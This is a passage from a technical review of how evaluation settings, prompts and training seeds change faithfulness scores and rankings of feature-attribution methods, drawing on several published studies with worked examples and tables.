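However, a smaller step adds intermediate readings without changing the images that a larger step would have produced. If pixels are removed in a fixed order and replaced with a fixed value, the image after 28 removals is the same whether they were removed one at a time or all at once. Adversarial effects from very small removals should therefore matter most for scores that depend on the first few readings, or for scores computed by removing each feature separately and then restoring it.

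As the four-feature example shows, a test with large steps can't distinguish two attributions that put the same features in each group but order them differently within the groups.

Wickstrøm and colleagues changed the step size together with other settings, but their MNIST results allow a rough estimate of its separate effect. Their scores look like sums of readings. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a step size of 28 gives 28 readings, and LRP's score of 25.19 would correspond to an average probability of 0.90. The settings they selected in saliency's favour gave scores close to double those under common settings, and the settings selected for KernelSHAP gave scores close to half. Steps of 14 and 56 pixels would have this effect if noise remained the replacement. Dividing each score by the number of readings gives these averages:

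| Method | 14 pixels per step | 28 pixels per step | 56 pixels per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.918 | 0.900 | 0.862 |
| Saliency | 0.742 | 0.723 | 0.694 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.879 | 0.855 | 0.824 |

If the step sizes inferred from the scores are right, quadrupling the step size lowered every method's average by about 0.05 and barely changed the ranking or the gaps between methods. The three methods are far apart here, though, and two methods whose averages differed by 0.01 might well swap places.

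The reconstruction also shows that halving the number of readings roughly halves the raw summed score without making any attribution more faithful, so readers can't compare summed scores from two papers without knowing the step size in each.

### Patch size

A test that removes patches ranks them by their total attribution. For example, one four-pixel patch might have a pixel with an attribution of 10 and three with zero, while another has 3 at every pixel. A pixel-by-pixel test would remove the pixel with 10 first, but a patch-based test would remove the second patch first, because its total is 12.

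Grouping pixels into patches discards more detail from a fine-grained map than from a coarse one. Grad-CAM's coarse map varies little within a small patch, so grouping mostly preserves its ranking of pixels. When the test removes single pixels, scattered maps leave the image speckled. Larger patches reduce this speckling, which should help coarse maps relative to scattered ones.

In Blücher and colleagues' experiments with random removal, the number of patches mattered more than their shape but less than the replacement value. This gives some idea of the size of the effect, but they measured how quickly the model's output fell, and a faster fall for every method would not necessarily change the ranking.

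The appropriate patch size also depends on the dataset. Stassin and colleagues used patches two pixels wide on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, so that each image had 256 patches, as on ImageNet. But if the object fills most of a CIFAR-10 image and a small part of an ImageNet image, each CIFAR-10 patch covers a smaller proportion of the object. Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude that scores are not comparable across datasets, because the evaluator has to choose the settings again for each one.

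### How much of the input to remove

Studies that use a metric such as comprehensiveness, which measures the output at one point, must choose how many features count as the explanation. In the four-feature model, removing the top feature lowers the output by 4 for A and 3 for B, so A is more faithful at 25 per cent. B is more faithful at 50 per cent, where removing the top two features lowers the output by 6 for A and 7 for B.

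*ICE* tests this setting on language models. Its measure keeps the highest-ranked tokens, deletes or replaces the rest, and rescales the model's output so that 1 is the output for the full text and 0 is the output for an empty one. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 for a full review, 0.50 for an empty input and 0.72 for the highest-ranked tokens alone. Those tokens then retain (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79 per cent, of the signal.

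A longer explanation usually retains more, so each explanation is compared with 50 random token sets of the same length. The win rate is the percentage of these sets that the explanation beats, and chance would give 50 per cent. The table shows win rates for attention weights and gradients in two languages, on GPT-2 and on LFM2, a newer model with 2.6 billion parameters.

| Model, language and attribution | 10% of tokens | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
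|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, German, attention | 47.2 | 52.7 | 57.0 | 61.7 | 66.6 |
| GPT-2, German, gradient | 54.5 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 42.0 |
| LFM2, German, attention | 42.2 | 52.3 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 55.2 |
| LFM2, German, gradient | 50.9 | 47.0 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 55.9 |
| GPT-2, French, attention | 48.1 | 49.0 | 48.2 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| GPT-2, French, gradient | 48.7 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 49.2 | 50.2 |
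| LFM2, French, attention | 76.6 | 64.0 | 66.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| LFM2, French, gradient | 60.2 | 66.9 | 71.8 | 75.3 | 78.1 |

The length of the explanation affects both which method wins and whether an attribution looks better than random. For GPT-2 on German, gradients have a win rate of 54.5 against 47.2 for the other method when the explanation is a tenth of the tokens, but 42.0 against 66.6 when it is half. The win rate for gradients therefore falls from above chance to below it. On LFM2, the lead changes twice in each language. Only GPT-2 on French keeps the same leader at every length, and there both methods stay within three points of chance.

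The table has no confidence intervals. *ICE* uses 500 examples per dataset in its main experiments. If the table does too, the standard error of a single win rate would be at most 2.2 points. The 24.6-point gap for GPT-2 on German would then be far too large to be due to chance, but some of the lead changes on LFM2 are less certain. On French, gradients lead by only 2.9 points at 20 per cent, and attention by only 1.8 at 40 per cent. The table also gives GPT-2's attention on French a win rate of 49.0 at 20 per cent, while *ICE* reports 15.8 elsewhere for what appears to be the same model, language and length. This difference of 33 points is unexplained, and it is larger than any gap between the two methods in the table.

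Tests that remove features step by step avoid choosing a single length, but they still need a stopping point. An evaluator can remove every pixel, remove a fixed share of them, or, as Wickstrøm and colleagues mention, stop when the prediction changes. With this last option, the stopping point differs between images and between methods, so it is another setting that affects the comparison.

Evaluating a language model also requires choosing the wording of the prompt. *ICE* compares several prompts on GPT-2. With a standard prompt for classifying movie-review sentences, attention beat gradients by 72.7 to 62.0. With a minimal prompt, attention lost by 43.4 to 55.2. On a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, attention led by 71.5 points under one prompt and trailed by 2.7 under another. GPT-2 got only 31 to 34 per cent of those three-option questions right, about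 what guessing would give, so it was hardly doing the task under any prompt. A new prompt also changes what the model computes, so the faithfulness of the two methods may really change with the prompt.

### Rescaling, and the choice between area and correlation

Attribution methods produce numbers on different scales, so evaluators often rescale them first, for example by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Such a rescaling does not affect a deletion score, because the test uses only the order of the features, which stays the same. Wickstrøm and colleagues count rescaling on and off as separate settings among their eighteen, although they use the area under the curve throughout. Unless their rescaling changed the order of the pixels, half of the settings repeat the other half, apart from random noise in the replacement.

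Taking absolute values changes the order in which the test removes features. Suppose three features contribute 4, −3 and 1 to an output of 2. If an attribution reports these contributions exactly, the test removes the 4 first, then the 1, then the −3. The outputs are 2, −2, −3 and 0, which average −0.75. With absolute values, the −3 goes second, the outputs are 2, −2, 1 and 0, and the average rises to 0.25. The same correct attribution gets a worse score because taking absolute values discards its signs.

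Correlation scores depend on the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. Suppose three features have true contributions of 5, 4 and 1. Attribution P gives them 100, 2 and 1, and attribution Q gives them 4, 5 and 1. P has the right order, so it has the lower, and therefore better, deletion average. Its readings are 10, 5, 1 and 0 (average 4.0), and Q's are 10, 6, 1 and 0 (average 4.25). But if the evaluator removes each feature separately and correlates the drops with the attributions, Q scores 0.88 and P scores 0.70. Q scores higher because its values are close to the true contributions, even though it swaps the top two features, while P makes the first feature look fifty times as important as the second.

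Both results are valid, because someone who wants to know which features matter most would prefer P, while someone who reads the attributions as shares of the output would prefer Q. According to Wickstrøm and colleagues, researchers regularly use both kinds of score.

### Searching for settings that favour a method

An evaluator who knows how sensitive the scores are could choose the settings after seeing the results. Wickstrøm and colleagues treat this as an attack on the evaluation and measure how effective it can be. Published work has used every option in their eighteen settings, including the three replacements (uniform noise, normally distributed noise and blur), so a reviewer would have little reason to object to any of them.

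They define two optimisation problems. The first, intra-manipulation, looks for the setting that gives one method its best score:

$$\max_{a \in A}\ F(f, x, e, a, b, c),$$

where $A$ is the set of acceptable values for the setting $a$. The search can cover several settings at once. The second, inter-manipulation, tries to make a chosen method $m$ look good in comparison with its rivals:

$$\max_{a \in A}\ \Big[F(f, x, e_m, a, b, c) - \sum_{m' \neq m} F(f, x, e_{m'}, a, b, c)\Big].$$

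Here $e_m$ is the attribution from the favoured method, and the sum runs over the others. The formulas are written for scores where higher is better, but lower is better in the experiments, so the search there has to minimise. There are only eighteen combinations, so an evaluator can try them all.

The experiments compare LRP, saliency and KernelSHAP on four datasets: MNIST digits, FashionMNIST clothing images, PneumoniaMNIST chest X-rays, and ImageNet photographs. LeNet, a small convolutional network, classifies the first three, and ResNet18 classifies ImageNet. All the experiments start from a common choice of settings, with uniform noise, no rescaling and a step size equal to the image width.

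Intra-manipulation lowered every score by 66 to 82 per cent. For instance, LRP's score on MNIST fell from 25.20 to 7.86, and saliency's on PneumoniaMNIST fell from 23.28 to 4.23. If the scores are sums, doubling the step size would explain much of the drop. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that these scores can't be compared between methods, since each may come from different settings. The scores would still mislead a reader who saw one method's optimised score next to another method's ordinary score.

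Inter-manipulation applies the same settings to all three methods, so its comparisons look fair. The table gives the winner and its score margin over the runner-up.

| Dataset and number of images | Common settings | Selected for LRP | Selected for saliency | Selected for KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | Saliency by 3.71 | LRP by 8.44 | Saliency by 7.68 | Saliency by 1.81 |
| FashionMNIST, 1,000 | Saliency by 5.80 | Saliency by 0.67 | Saliency by 5.53 | Saliency by 5.53 |
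| PneumoniaMNIST, 500 | LRP by 0.75 | LRP by 1.77 | Saliency by 0.38 | KernelSHAP by 0.40 |
| ImageNet, 100 | Saliency by 3.79 | Saliency by 4.09 | Saliency by 19.58 | Saliency by 0.45 |

On PneumoniaMNIST, each of the three methods can be the winner. On MNIST the replacement value alone is enough to change the result, since saliency wins with noise and LRP with blur. On FashionMNIST and ImageNet, saliency wins every reported comparison. (KernelSHAP's score under common settings on FashionMNIST is 18.28 in one table and 21.45 in the others, which would make saliency's margin either 2.63 or 5.80.)

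Some of the reversals are more convincing than others. On MNIST, LRP's lead of 8.44 and saliency's lead of 7.68 under other settings are both large, so the two results conflict. On PneumoniaMNIST, saliency and KernelSHAP win by only 0.38 and 0.40. If the scores are sums over at least 28 readings, these margins are differences of less than 0.015 in the average probability. Wickstrøm and colleagues give no confidence intervals for them, and another 500 X-rays might reverse the order under the same settings. Saliency's lead of 0.45 on ImageNet, from only 100 photographs, is just as uncertain.

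The formula for inter-manipulation is also flawed because it compares one method's score with the sum of two others. Raising all three scores by the same amount changes the result without changing how the methods compare. A search that minimises the formula can therefore select a setting with high scores over one in which the favoured method ranks first. This probably explains the results on FashionMNIST, where the search meant to favour KernelSHAP ended with the same scores as the one meant to favour saliency: 43.80 for LRP, 31.83 for saliency and 37.36 for KernelSHAP. A better objective would subtract the best rival's score from the favoured method's.

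Because of this flaw, a failed search doesn't show that a method loses under all eighteen settings. The eighteen also don't cover everything an evaluator could change. Wickstrøm and colleagues mention the order of removal and type of rescaling as further options, and they kept the area score fixed. As a defence, they propose averaging each method's rank over all the acceptable settings.

### The attribution method's own settings

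Attribution methods also have settings, such as the size of the patch that occlusion covers, the number of altered copies LIME uses and the seed for choosing them, and the number of noisy copies SmoothGrad uses. Changing these settings changes the attribution itself, while changing the test's settings affects only how the attribution is measured.

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) studied how such settings affect both attribution maps and their scores. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four networks all classified correctly. The networks were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a version of each trained to resist adversarial changes.

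A good patch size for occlusion depends on the size of the object, which the user may not know in advance. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on a black background, once 19 pixels wide and once 84. For the large ball, patches up to 29 pixels wide produced blank maps, because covering a small part of the ball hardly affected the prediction. For the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball.

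On the photographs, they computed a map for each value of a setting and compared the maps using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images. They also computed insertion and deletion scores for every map. In the ResNet-50 results below, the number after ± is the standard deviation across settings for each photograph, averaged over the photographs. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest region that, when blurred, suppresses the predicted class. Here the search starts from a random mask.

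| Setting changed | Similarity of maps (SSIM) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's seed | 0.56 | 0.722 ± 0.042 | 0.180 ± 0.028 |
| Meaningful Perturbation's seed | 0.72 | 0.618 ± 0.056 | 0.206 ± 0.052 |
| Occlusion patch, 52 to 54 pixels | 0.96 | 0.596 ± 0.023 | 0.258 ± 0.017 |
| Occlusion patch, 5 to 53 pixels | 0.82 | 0.485 ± 0.149 | 0.234 ± 0.089 |

Running LIME again with a new seed can produce a visibly different explanation of the same prediction. Yet Bansal and colleagues report that this sensitivity does not show up in the average scores over the dataset. Both findings can be true because changes on individual photographs cancel out in the average. Write the score of photograph $i$ under setting $s$ as

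$$y_{is} = m_i + a_s + e_{is},$$

where $m_i$ is the photograph's usual score, $a_s$ is a shift that the setting causes on all photographs, and $e_{is}$ is a change specific to that photograph. If the specific changes are independent, the average over $n$ photographs varies between settings with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{n}.$$

No seed is systematically better than another, so $a_s$ is zero and only the second term remains. For LIME on ResNet-50, the standard deviation is 0.042 on one photograph but only about 0.001 in the average over 1,735 photographs, because averaging divides it by the square root of 1,735. Benchmark scores can therefore be stable to two decimal places even though a doctor who runs LIME twice on one scan gets two different maps.

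The argument doesn't extend to patch size, where $a_s$ need not be zero. In the table, ResNet-50's average insertion score is 0.596 for patches of about 53 pixels and 0.485 over the wider range, which also includes 53, so the other four patch sizes must average about 0.46. The largest patch does worse on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 0.258 against about 0.23 for the others. Large patches produce smoother maps, so these results fit the earlier observation that spread-out maps do well on insertion and sharper ones on deletion. The claim that average scores hide the sensitivity holds for seeds and for changes of a pixel or so, but Bansal and colleagues' own figures contradict it for large changes in patch size.

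In their comparison of settings, changing the number of regions into which LIME divides an image moved the average insertion score over the dataset 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. For Meaningful Perturbation, the blur radius moved this average 16.6 times as much as the seed, and the number of optimisation steps moved it 74 times as much. A study that reports stability across seeds has therefore checked one of the settings that affect the average score least.

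How much the scores vary also depends on the network. Across the settings and metrics that Bansal and colleagues tested, the scores of individual explanations varied 2.4 times less on the two networks trained to resist adversarial changes. LIME's maps were a partial exception, possibly because LIME covers whole regions and this training protects only against small changes to pixels.

Zhu and colleagues likewise found that average insertion and deletion scores stayed almost the same across three seeds, in tests on 1,000 ImageNet images and five networks. Their method family, AttEXplore+, applies an adversarial attack to the image step by step and adds up the gradients along the way, and many of these attacks involve random choices. Zhu and colleagues take the result as evidence that the attributions are stable and reliable. It is good evidence that the average scores are stable, but averages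 over 1,000 images would vary about 32 times less than individual scores even if the maps changed a lot from seed to seed. Comparing the maps themselves, as Bansal and colleagues did, would show whether they are stable too.

Settings other than the seed did shift the averages in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. For one variant, insertion scores rose with the amount of added noise on all five networks, and they adopted the highest amount they had tried. They also selected an attack for each network to create their final method, AttEXplore++. On one vision transformer, the two best attacks gave insertion scores of 0.498 and 0.410, so the choice of attack matters a good deal. Several scores in the final comparison with other methods are identical to those in the comparison of attacks, which suggests that both comparisons used the same images. Tuning a method on the images used to compare it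 with other methods gives it an advantage similar to that from intra-manipulation, although the intention is different.

Which method ranks higher also depends on whether insertion or deletion is given priority. AttEXplore++ scored better than its predecessor, AttEXplore, on insertion but worse on deletion for all five networks. On Inception-v3, a convolutional network, insertion improved from 0.461 to 0.534 while deletion worsened from 0.029 to 0.050. Zhu and colleagues call the new method superior because they had given priority to insertion.

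### Random draws inside the metric

Seeds can affect the test as well as the attribution. Faithfulness correlation draws random subsets of features, and the number of draws is a setting. In a tutorial for Quantus, a software library of explanation metrics, the ranking of four methods changes across twelve combinations of two replacement values, three subset sizes and two correlation measures (Pearson and Spearman). Occlusion takes each of the four ranks in three of the twelve combinations, so its rank appears extremely sensitive to these settings.

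Some of the changes in ranking between settings may be due to chance. The tutorial draws only ten subsets for each of 200 CIFAR-10 images. When there is no real relationship, a correlation computed from ten points has a standard error of about 0.33, which falls to about 0.024 when averaged over 200 images. In one of the twelve settings, integrated gradients scores 0.081 and occlusion 0.079. Both scores are more than three standard errors above zero, but the gap between them is far smaller than one standard error, so new subsets could easily swap their ranks.

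Fixing the seed would make the tutorial's ranking repeatable but not more accurate. Using 1,000 subsets per image instead of ten would reduce the sampling error to a tenth of its size, but would take a hundred times as much compute.

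## Training seeds and the model being explained

Drawing more subsets makes a faithfulness score more precise because the model stays the same throughout. A new training seed produces a new model that may rely on different features, so the two models' attributions may differ even when both are correct.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary choices such as the seed then determine which model it returns. In vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, D'Amour and colleagues found that equally accurate models behaved differently on "stress tests", which use inputs chosen to probe what a model has learned.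 Even models that differed only in their seed could learn different shortcuts.

If nearly every husky in the training photographs stands in snow, one seed might produce a network that identifies huskies by the snow and another seed a network that identifies them by their ears. Both would label the test photographs correctly, but a heatmap that highlights the snow would be faithful only to the first. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on synthetic images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the label. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images while using only the objects at the edge.

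A linear model shows exactly how the seed can decide this. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, the correct output is four times their shared value, and the model is $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Any two weights that add up to 4 give perfect predictions. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its feature's value, so here it always changes both by the same amount. The difference $d = w_1 - w_2$ therefore keeps the value it had in the random initial weights, and training ends at

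$$w_1 = \frac{4+d}{2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{4-d}{2}.$$

The table shows three seeds for the input (1, 1), with zeros as the replacement value.

| Initial difference $d$ | Final weights | Gradient times input | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 1.67 |
| −2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 4, 1, 0 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0, 0 | 1.33 |

Each of the three attributions is exactly right for its own model, but they are not interchangeable. If an evaluator tested the attribution (3, 1) on the model with weights 1 and 3, the outputs would be 4, 3 and 0, and the score would worsen to 2.33.

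### Attributions, scores and rankings can change separately

Retraining can change the attributions, the faithfulness scores and the ranking of the methods, and one of these can change a lot while another stays the same. The first two rows of the table have different most important features but the same deletion score. Between the first and last rows, the most important feature stays the same but the deletion score improves from 1.67 to 1.33, even though gradient times input was already perfect.

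As with a change of settings, a change of seed can move the scores without a rank reversal. Write the score of method $m$ on the model from seed $s$ as

$$F_{ms} = \mu_m + a_s + e_{ms},$$

where $\mu_m$ is the method's average over seeds, $a_s$ is a shift that the seed causes for every method, and $e_{ms}$ is a change specific to that method and seed. The shift $a_s$ cancels when one compares two methods on the same model. If the specific changes are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, two methods whose averages differ by $\Delta$ swap places with probability

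$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.02$, a gap of 0.03 between two methods reverses for about one seed in seven, and a gap of 0.2 practically never does. So a study that reports only how much the scores vary between seeds leaves open how often the ranking changes, which also depends on the gaps and on how much of the variation the methods share.

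### Why outputs on masked inputs depend on initialisation

In the linear model, the seed doesn't affect the output for any input from the data, because the two features are always equal in the data. The seed matters only when an evaluator removes one feature and leaves the other. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that the same thing happens in neural networks.

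Hase and colleagues think the usual objection to out-of-distribution inputs, that it is unclear why the output fell, is too weak. They say the cause is clear for any particular trained model, because the evaluator replaced some features and this changed the output. Asking what the model would have done if masked inputs had been familiar to it means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

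Hase and colleagues start their own argument from the premise that people expect an attribution to show how the model has learned to treat features as evidence. Suppose someone trains BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify the sentiment of single words, and then measures a word's importance by replacing it with the mask token. Every masked input is then a lone mask token, which the model never saw in this training. If the model gives "good" a probability of 0.95 of being positive, the word's importance is 0.45 when the mask gets 0.5, but only 0.05 when the mask gets 0.9. The sentiment data don't determine which probability the model gives the mask. They conclude that this depends largely on the random seed, the model's prior (its tendencies before it has seen the data) and training settings such as regularisation. In the linear model, for instance, a penalty on large weights would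 shrink $d$ towards zero.

The same reasoning applies to every score that uses outputs on masked inputs, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Hase and colleagues borrow a term from earlier work and call such explanations and scores "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey a different kind of information than people expect.

This objection is to how people interpret the scores, and it leaves open whether the scores are correct about the model. The attribution (3, 1) is faithful to the model with weights 3 and 1, even though the difference between those weights is left over from initialisation. Someone who wants to know why a deployed model rejected a loan application needs an explanation of that model, including any effects of its initialisation, but the same numbers would mislead someone who wants to know what the model learned from the data.

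### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues propose adding masked inputs to the training data, which they call counterfactual training. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens, chosen at random. The model then learns from data what to do when most of a text is missing.

To test counterfactual training, the researchers first measured accuracy after removing 20, 50 or 80 per cent of tokens at random, comparing five ways of removing them. They used ten seeds each of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, on two tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the reviews, ordinary BERT models lost up to 10.45 points more accuracy when the tokens' internal representations were replaced with zeros than when the tokens were replaced with mask tokens.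 They tried counterfactual training on the sentence task, where it raised BERT's accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between the replacement methods included in the training. Accuracy on intact text fell by about 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

They then computed sufficiency and comprehensiveness for several attribution methods, again using ten BERT seeds per dataset for each kind of training. Scores were often much worse after counterfactual training. One of their methods tries random sets of tokens and keeps the set with the best score. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, its comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues attribute the drop to how easily unfamiliar inputs push ordinary models to extreme outputs, which lets a search find sets of tokens that score well.

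The order of the methods also changed. The table gives sufficiency on the sentence task in percentage points (lower is better), with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Anchors searches for a small set of words that almost always preserves the prediction.

| Method | Ordinary training | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.93 ± 1.53 | 30.96 ± 1.87 |
| LIME | 20.00 ± 2.02 | 27.08 ± 1.68 |
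| Integrated gradients | 43.76 ± 3.27 | 32.91 ± 2.36 |

Anchors beats LIME on ordinary models and loses to it on the others, and the two methods' intervals don't overlap in either case. The rank correlation between the orderings of all eight methods on the two groups of models is 0.79.

These results show that the scores depend heavily on whether and how the model learned to handle masked text. They don't show how much the scores depend on the seed, because Hase and colleagues averaged over their ten models and computed intervals by resampling texts and models together. If the argument about initialisation is right, scores should vary less from seed to seed after counterfactual training. In their main results for five datasets, about three quarters of the intervals are narrower after this training. But the comprehensiveness scores are also smaller, which would tend to narrow the intervals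 anyway, and on one fact-checking dataset most of the sufficiency intervals are wider.

The remedy, counterfactual training, is also open to objection because it produces a different model. Hase and colleagues dismissed the usual complaint about out-of-distribution inputs on the same ground, that it was really about a different model. In the linear example, suppose we add a copy of every training input with one of its two features, chosen at random, set to zero and the target left unchanged. Least-squares training now has a single solution, with both weights equal to 2.4 whatever the seed. This removes the dependence on initialisation, but an attribution computed on the new model is wrong for both original models, whose weights were 3 and 1 in one and 1 and 3 in the other. The new model also outputs 4.8 on the intact input, where the correct answer is 4. Neural networks are flexible enough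 to fit both kinds of input better than this, which is presumably why BERT lost so little accuracy.

The remedy therefore suits developers who are willing to train and deploy the altered model, but not an auditor who has to explain an existing one. Hase and colleagues recommend it anyway, and say it would be a mistake to prefer ordinary models because they get better scores. They also acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to remove the seed's influence, because the masks in training are random, while those in a faithfulness test come from an attribution method. Training on real explanations instead could take up to a thousand times as many runs of the model. When they tried a limited version of such training, the scores were sometimes close to those of ordinary models.

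### How much the attributions change

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a small convolutional network, on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their random choices, and their accuracy ranged from 87.4 to 89.1 per cent. For each photograph, Woerl and colleagues computed the mean attribution $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of every pixel across the copies, and summarised them in a signal-to-noise ratio:

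$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2}.$$

A value below 1 means that the part of the map that changes with the seed is larger than the part that all the copies share. The ratio also gives a rough estimate of the cosine similarity between two copies' maps, which is 1 for maps that are identical up to scale and 0 for unrelated ones. The expected dot product of two independent maps is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ and the expected squared length of one map is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma\rVert^2$, so their cosine similarity should be about $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1+\mathrm{SNR}^2)$. The last column below applies this formula to Woerl and colleagues' averages. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

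| Attribution method | SNR | Approximate similarity between two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.386 | 0.13 |
| Gradient | 0.589 | 0.26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.650 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.681 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.695 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 2.363 | 0.85 |

Only Grad-CAM had an SNR above 1, on this network and on the others tested. Its lead may be partly an artefact. Grad-CAM normally sets negative values to zero, so its maps share a positive average, which the formula counts as signal. Maps of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an SNR of 1.73 despite having no pattern in common. However, Woerl and colleagues got a similar ranking of the methods when they used structural similarity instead on four photographs. LIME's SNR may be too low, because variation from its own random sampling may count as training noise here.

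The initial weights cause only part of the variation. When Woerl and colleagues gave every copy the same initial weights and varied only the other random choices in training, such as which images went into each batch, the average SNR for gradients rose from 0.694 to 0.830. In smaller experiments, wider networks had less noise and deeper ones had more. Adding nonlinear operations increased the noise sharply.

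Woerl and colleagues propose averaging the maps of many copies. Averaging 30 maps raises the SNR by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. This suits their purpose, which is to learn about the world from a network, for example which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will develop. Which network produced the map matters for faithfulness but not for that purpose. The average gradient is the exact gradient of an ensemble that averages the copies' raw class scores, so an evaluator would have to run the deletion test on the ensemble. The average map could score worse on a single copy than that copy's own noisy map and still be more informative about the data. They did not compute faithfulness scores, and they point out that the variability doesn't mean the attributions are wrong.

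Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison for text in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and compressed versions of both twice on each of four datasets. The two runs started from the same pretrained network but differed in the initial weights of the classification layers added on top. The two models in each pair agreed on 88 to 98 per cent of predictions. For the texts on which they agreed, Zafar and colleagues took the quarter of tokens that each model's attribution ranked highest and measured the overlap as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either.

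This overlap averaged 68 per cent for saliency, 67 for SmoothGrad, 65 for KernelSHAP and 56 for integrated gradients. The measure is strict, so an overlap of 56 per cent means that about 72 per cent of the top tokens are the same, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The overlap can be much lower for individual sentences. Two models that both classified a review of a suspense film as positive shared only two of their top six tokens, "at" and "yarn". One also had "substance" and "coloring" in its top six, and the other had "heart" and "suspense".

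KernelSHAP uses only a model's outputs on masked texts, so two models that gave the same outputs on those texts would have identical KernelSHAP attributions apart from sampling error. The two models here agree only on intact texts, and an overlap of only 65 per cent suggests that they differ on masked ones, as Hase and colleagues' argument predicts. At least some of the disagreement between their attributions would then correctly reflect a difference between the models. Zafar and colleagues instead treat the disagreement as a failure of the attribution methods, because they regard the two models as almost functionally equivalent.

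Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained model with a copy whose added layers had random, untrained weights. The overlap was 69 per cent for saliency, as high as between two trained models, but only 29 per cent for KernelSHAP. Saliency's overlap is probably high because the model and its copy share the pretrained network beneath the added layers. Because that network is shared, retraining the whole network might change the attributions more than they found.

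Zafar and colleagues measure faithfulness as the percentage of tokens that one must remove, most important first, before the prediction changes. They report it for one of the two trained models and for the untrained copy, so we can't tell how much it changes with the seed. On the untrained copy of BERT for film reviews, the prediction changed after removing 26 per cent of tokens when KernelSHAP ranked them and 49 per cent when they were ranked by random scores. They find it worrying that attributions beat random scores on a model that has not learned the task, but a faithful method should do this, because an untrained model also computes its output from its input. A good faithfulness score is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything sensible.

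Some results look much more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method for detecting whether a model relies on cues related to a person's sex, and reports that its correlations are stable across seeds. OSCAR divides each image into regions, ranks them by average attribution, and takes each region's median rank over the test set. It then compares these rankings between models, for example between one that diagnoses fluid around the lungs and one that predicts the patient's sex.

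This is compatible with Woerl and colleagues' results. A median over about a thousand images hides changes on individual images, just as averaging over photographs hid the changes caused by LIME's seed. By default, Achara and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, the steadiest method in Woerl and colleagues' comparison, and they started every network from pretrained weights. OSCAR's correlations measure how much models agree about which regions matter, but computing them doesn't involve removing those regions to check whether the attributions are faithful.

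### How much the scores and rankings change

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, report faithfulness scores across seeds. They trained four kinds of network, with three seeds each, to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafer maps. They explained the vision transformer with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through the layers to estimate how much each patch contributes, and the other three networks with Grad-CAM. The table gives deletion scores averaged over the three seeds, with zeros as the replacement value, and lower scores are better.

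| Network | Attribution method | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny (vision transformer) | Attention rollout | 0.211 |
| Swin-Tiny (transformer that keeps a spatial map) | Grad-CAM | 0.432 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules | Grad-CAM | 0.495 |
| DenseNet121 (convolutional) | Grad-CAM | 0.525 |

The standard deviation of this average across seeds was below 0.02 for every network, and the four networks ranked in the same order at each seed. Each seed's average covers only 198 images, whose scores vary widely. If Jia and colleagues drew new images for each seed, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, so retraining would add almost nothing.

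The vision transformer's lead is far too large for a change of seed to reverse. The gap of 0.030 between the last two networks is less secure. If the standard deviation is close to 0.02 for both, the formula above gives about a one-in-seven chance that new training runs would swap them, and three seeds without a swap are consistent with that. Jia and colleagues also replaced one of Swin-Tiny's original seeds because it produced what they call a degenerate initialisation, so that network's standard deviation leaves out the seed that behaved most differently.

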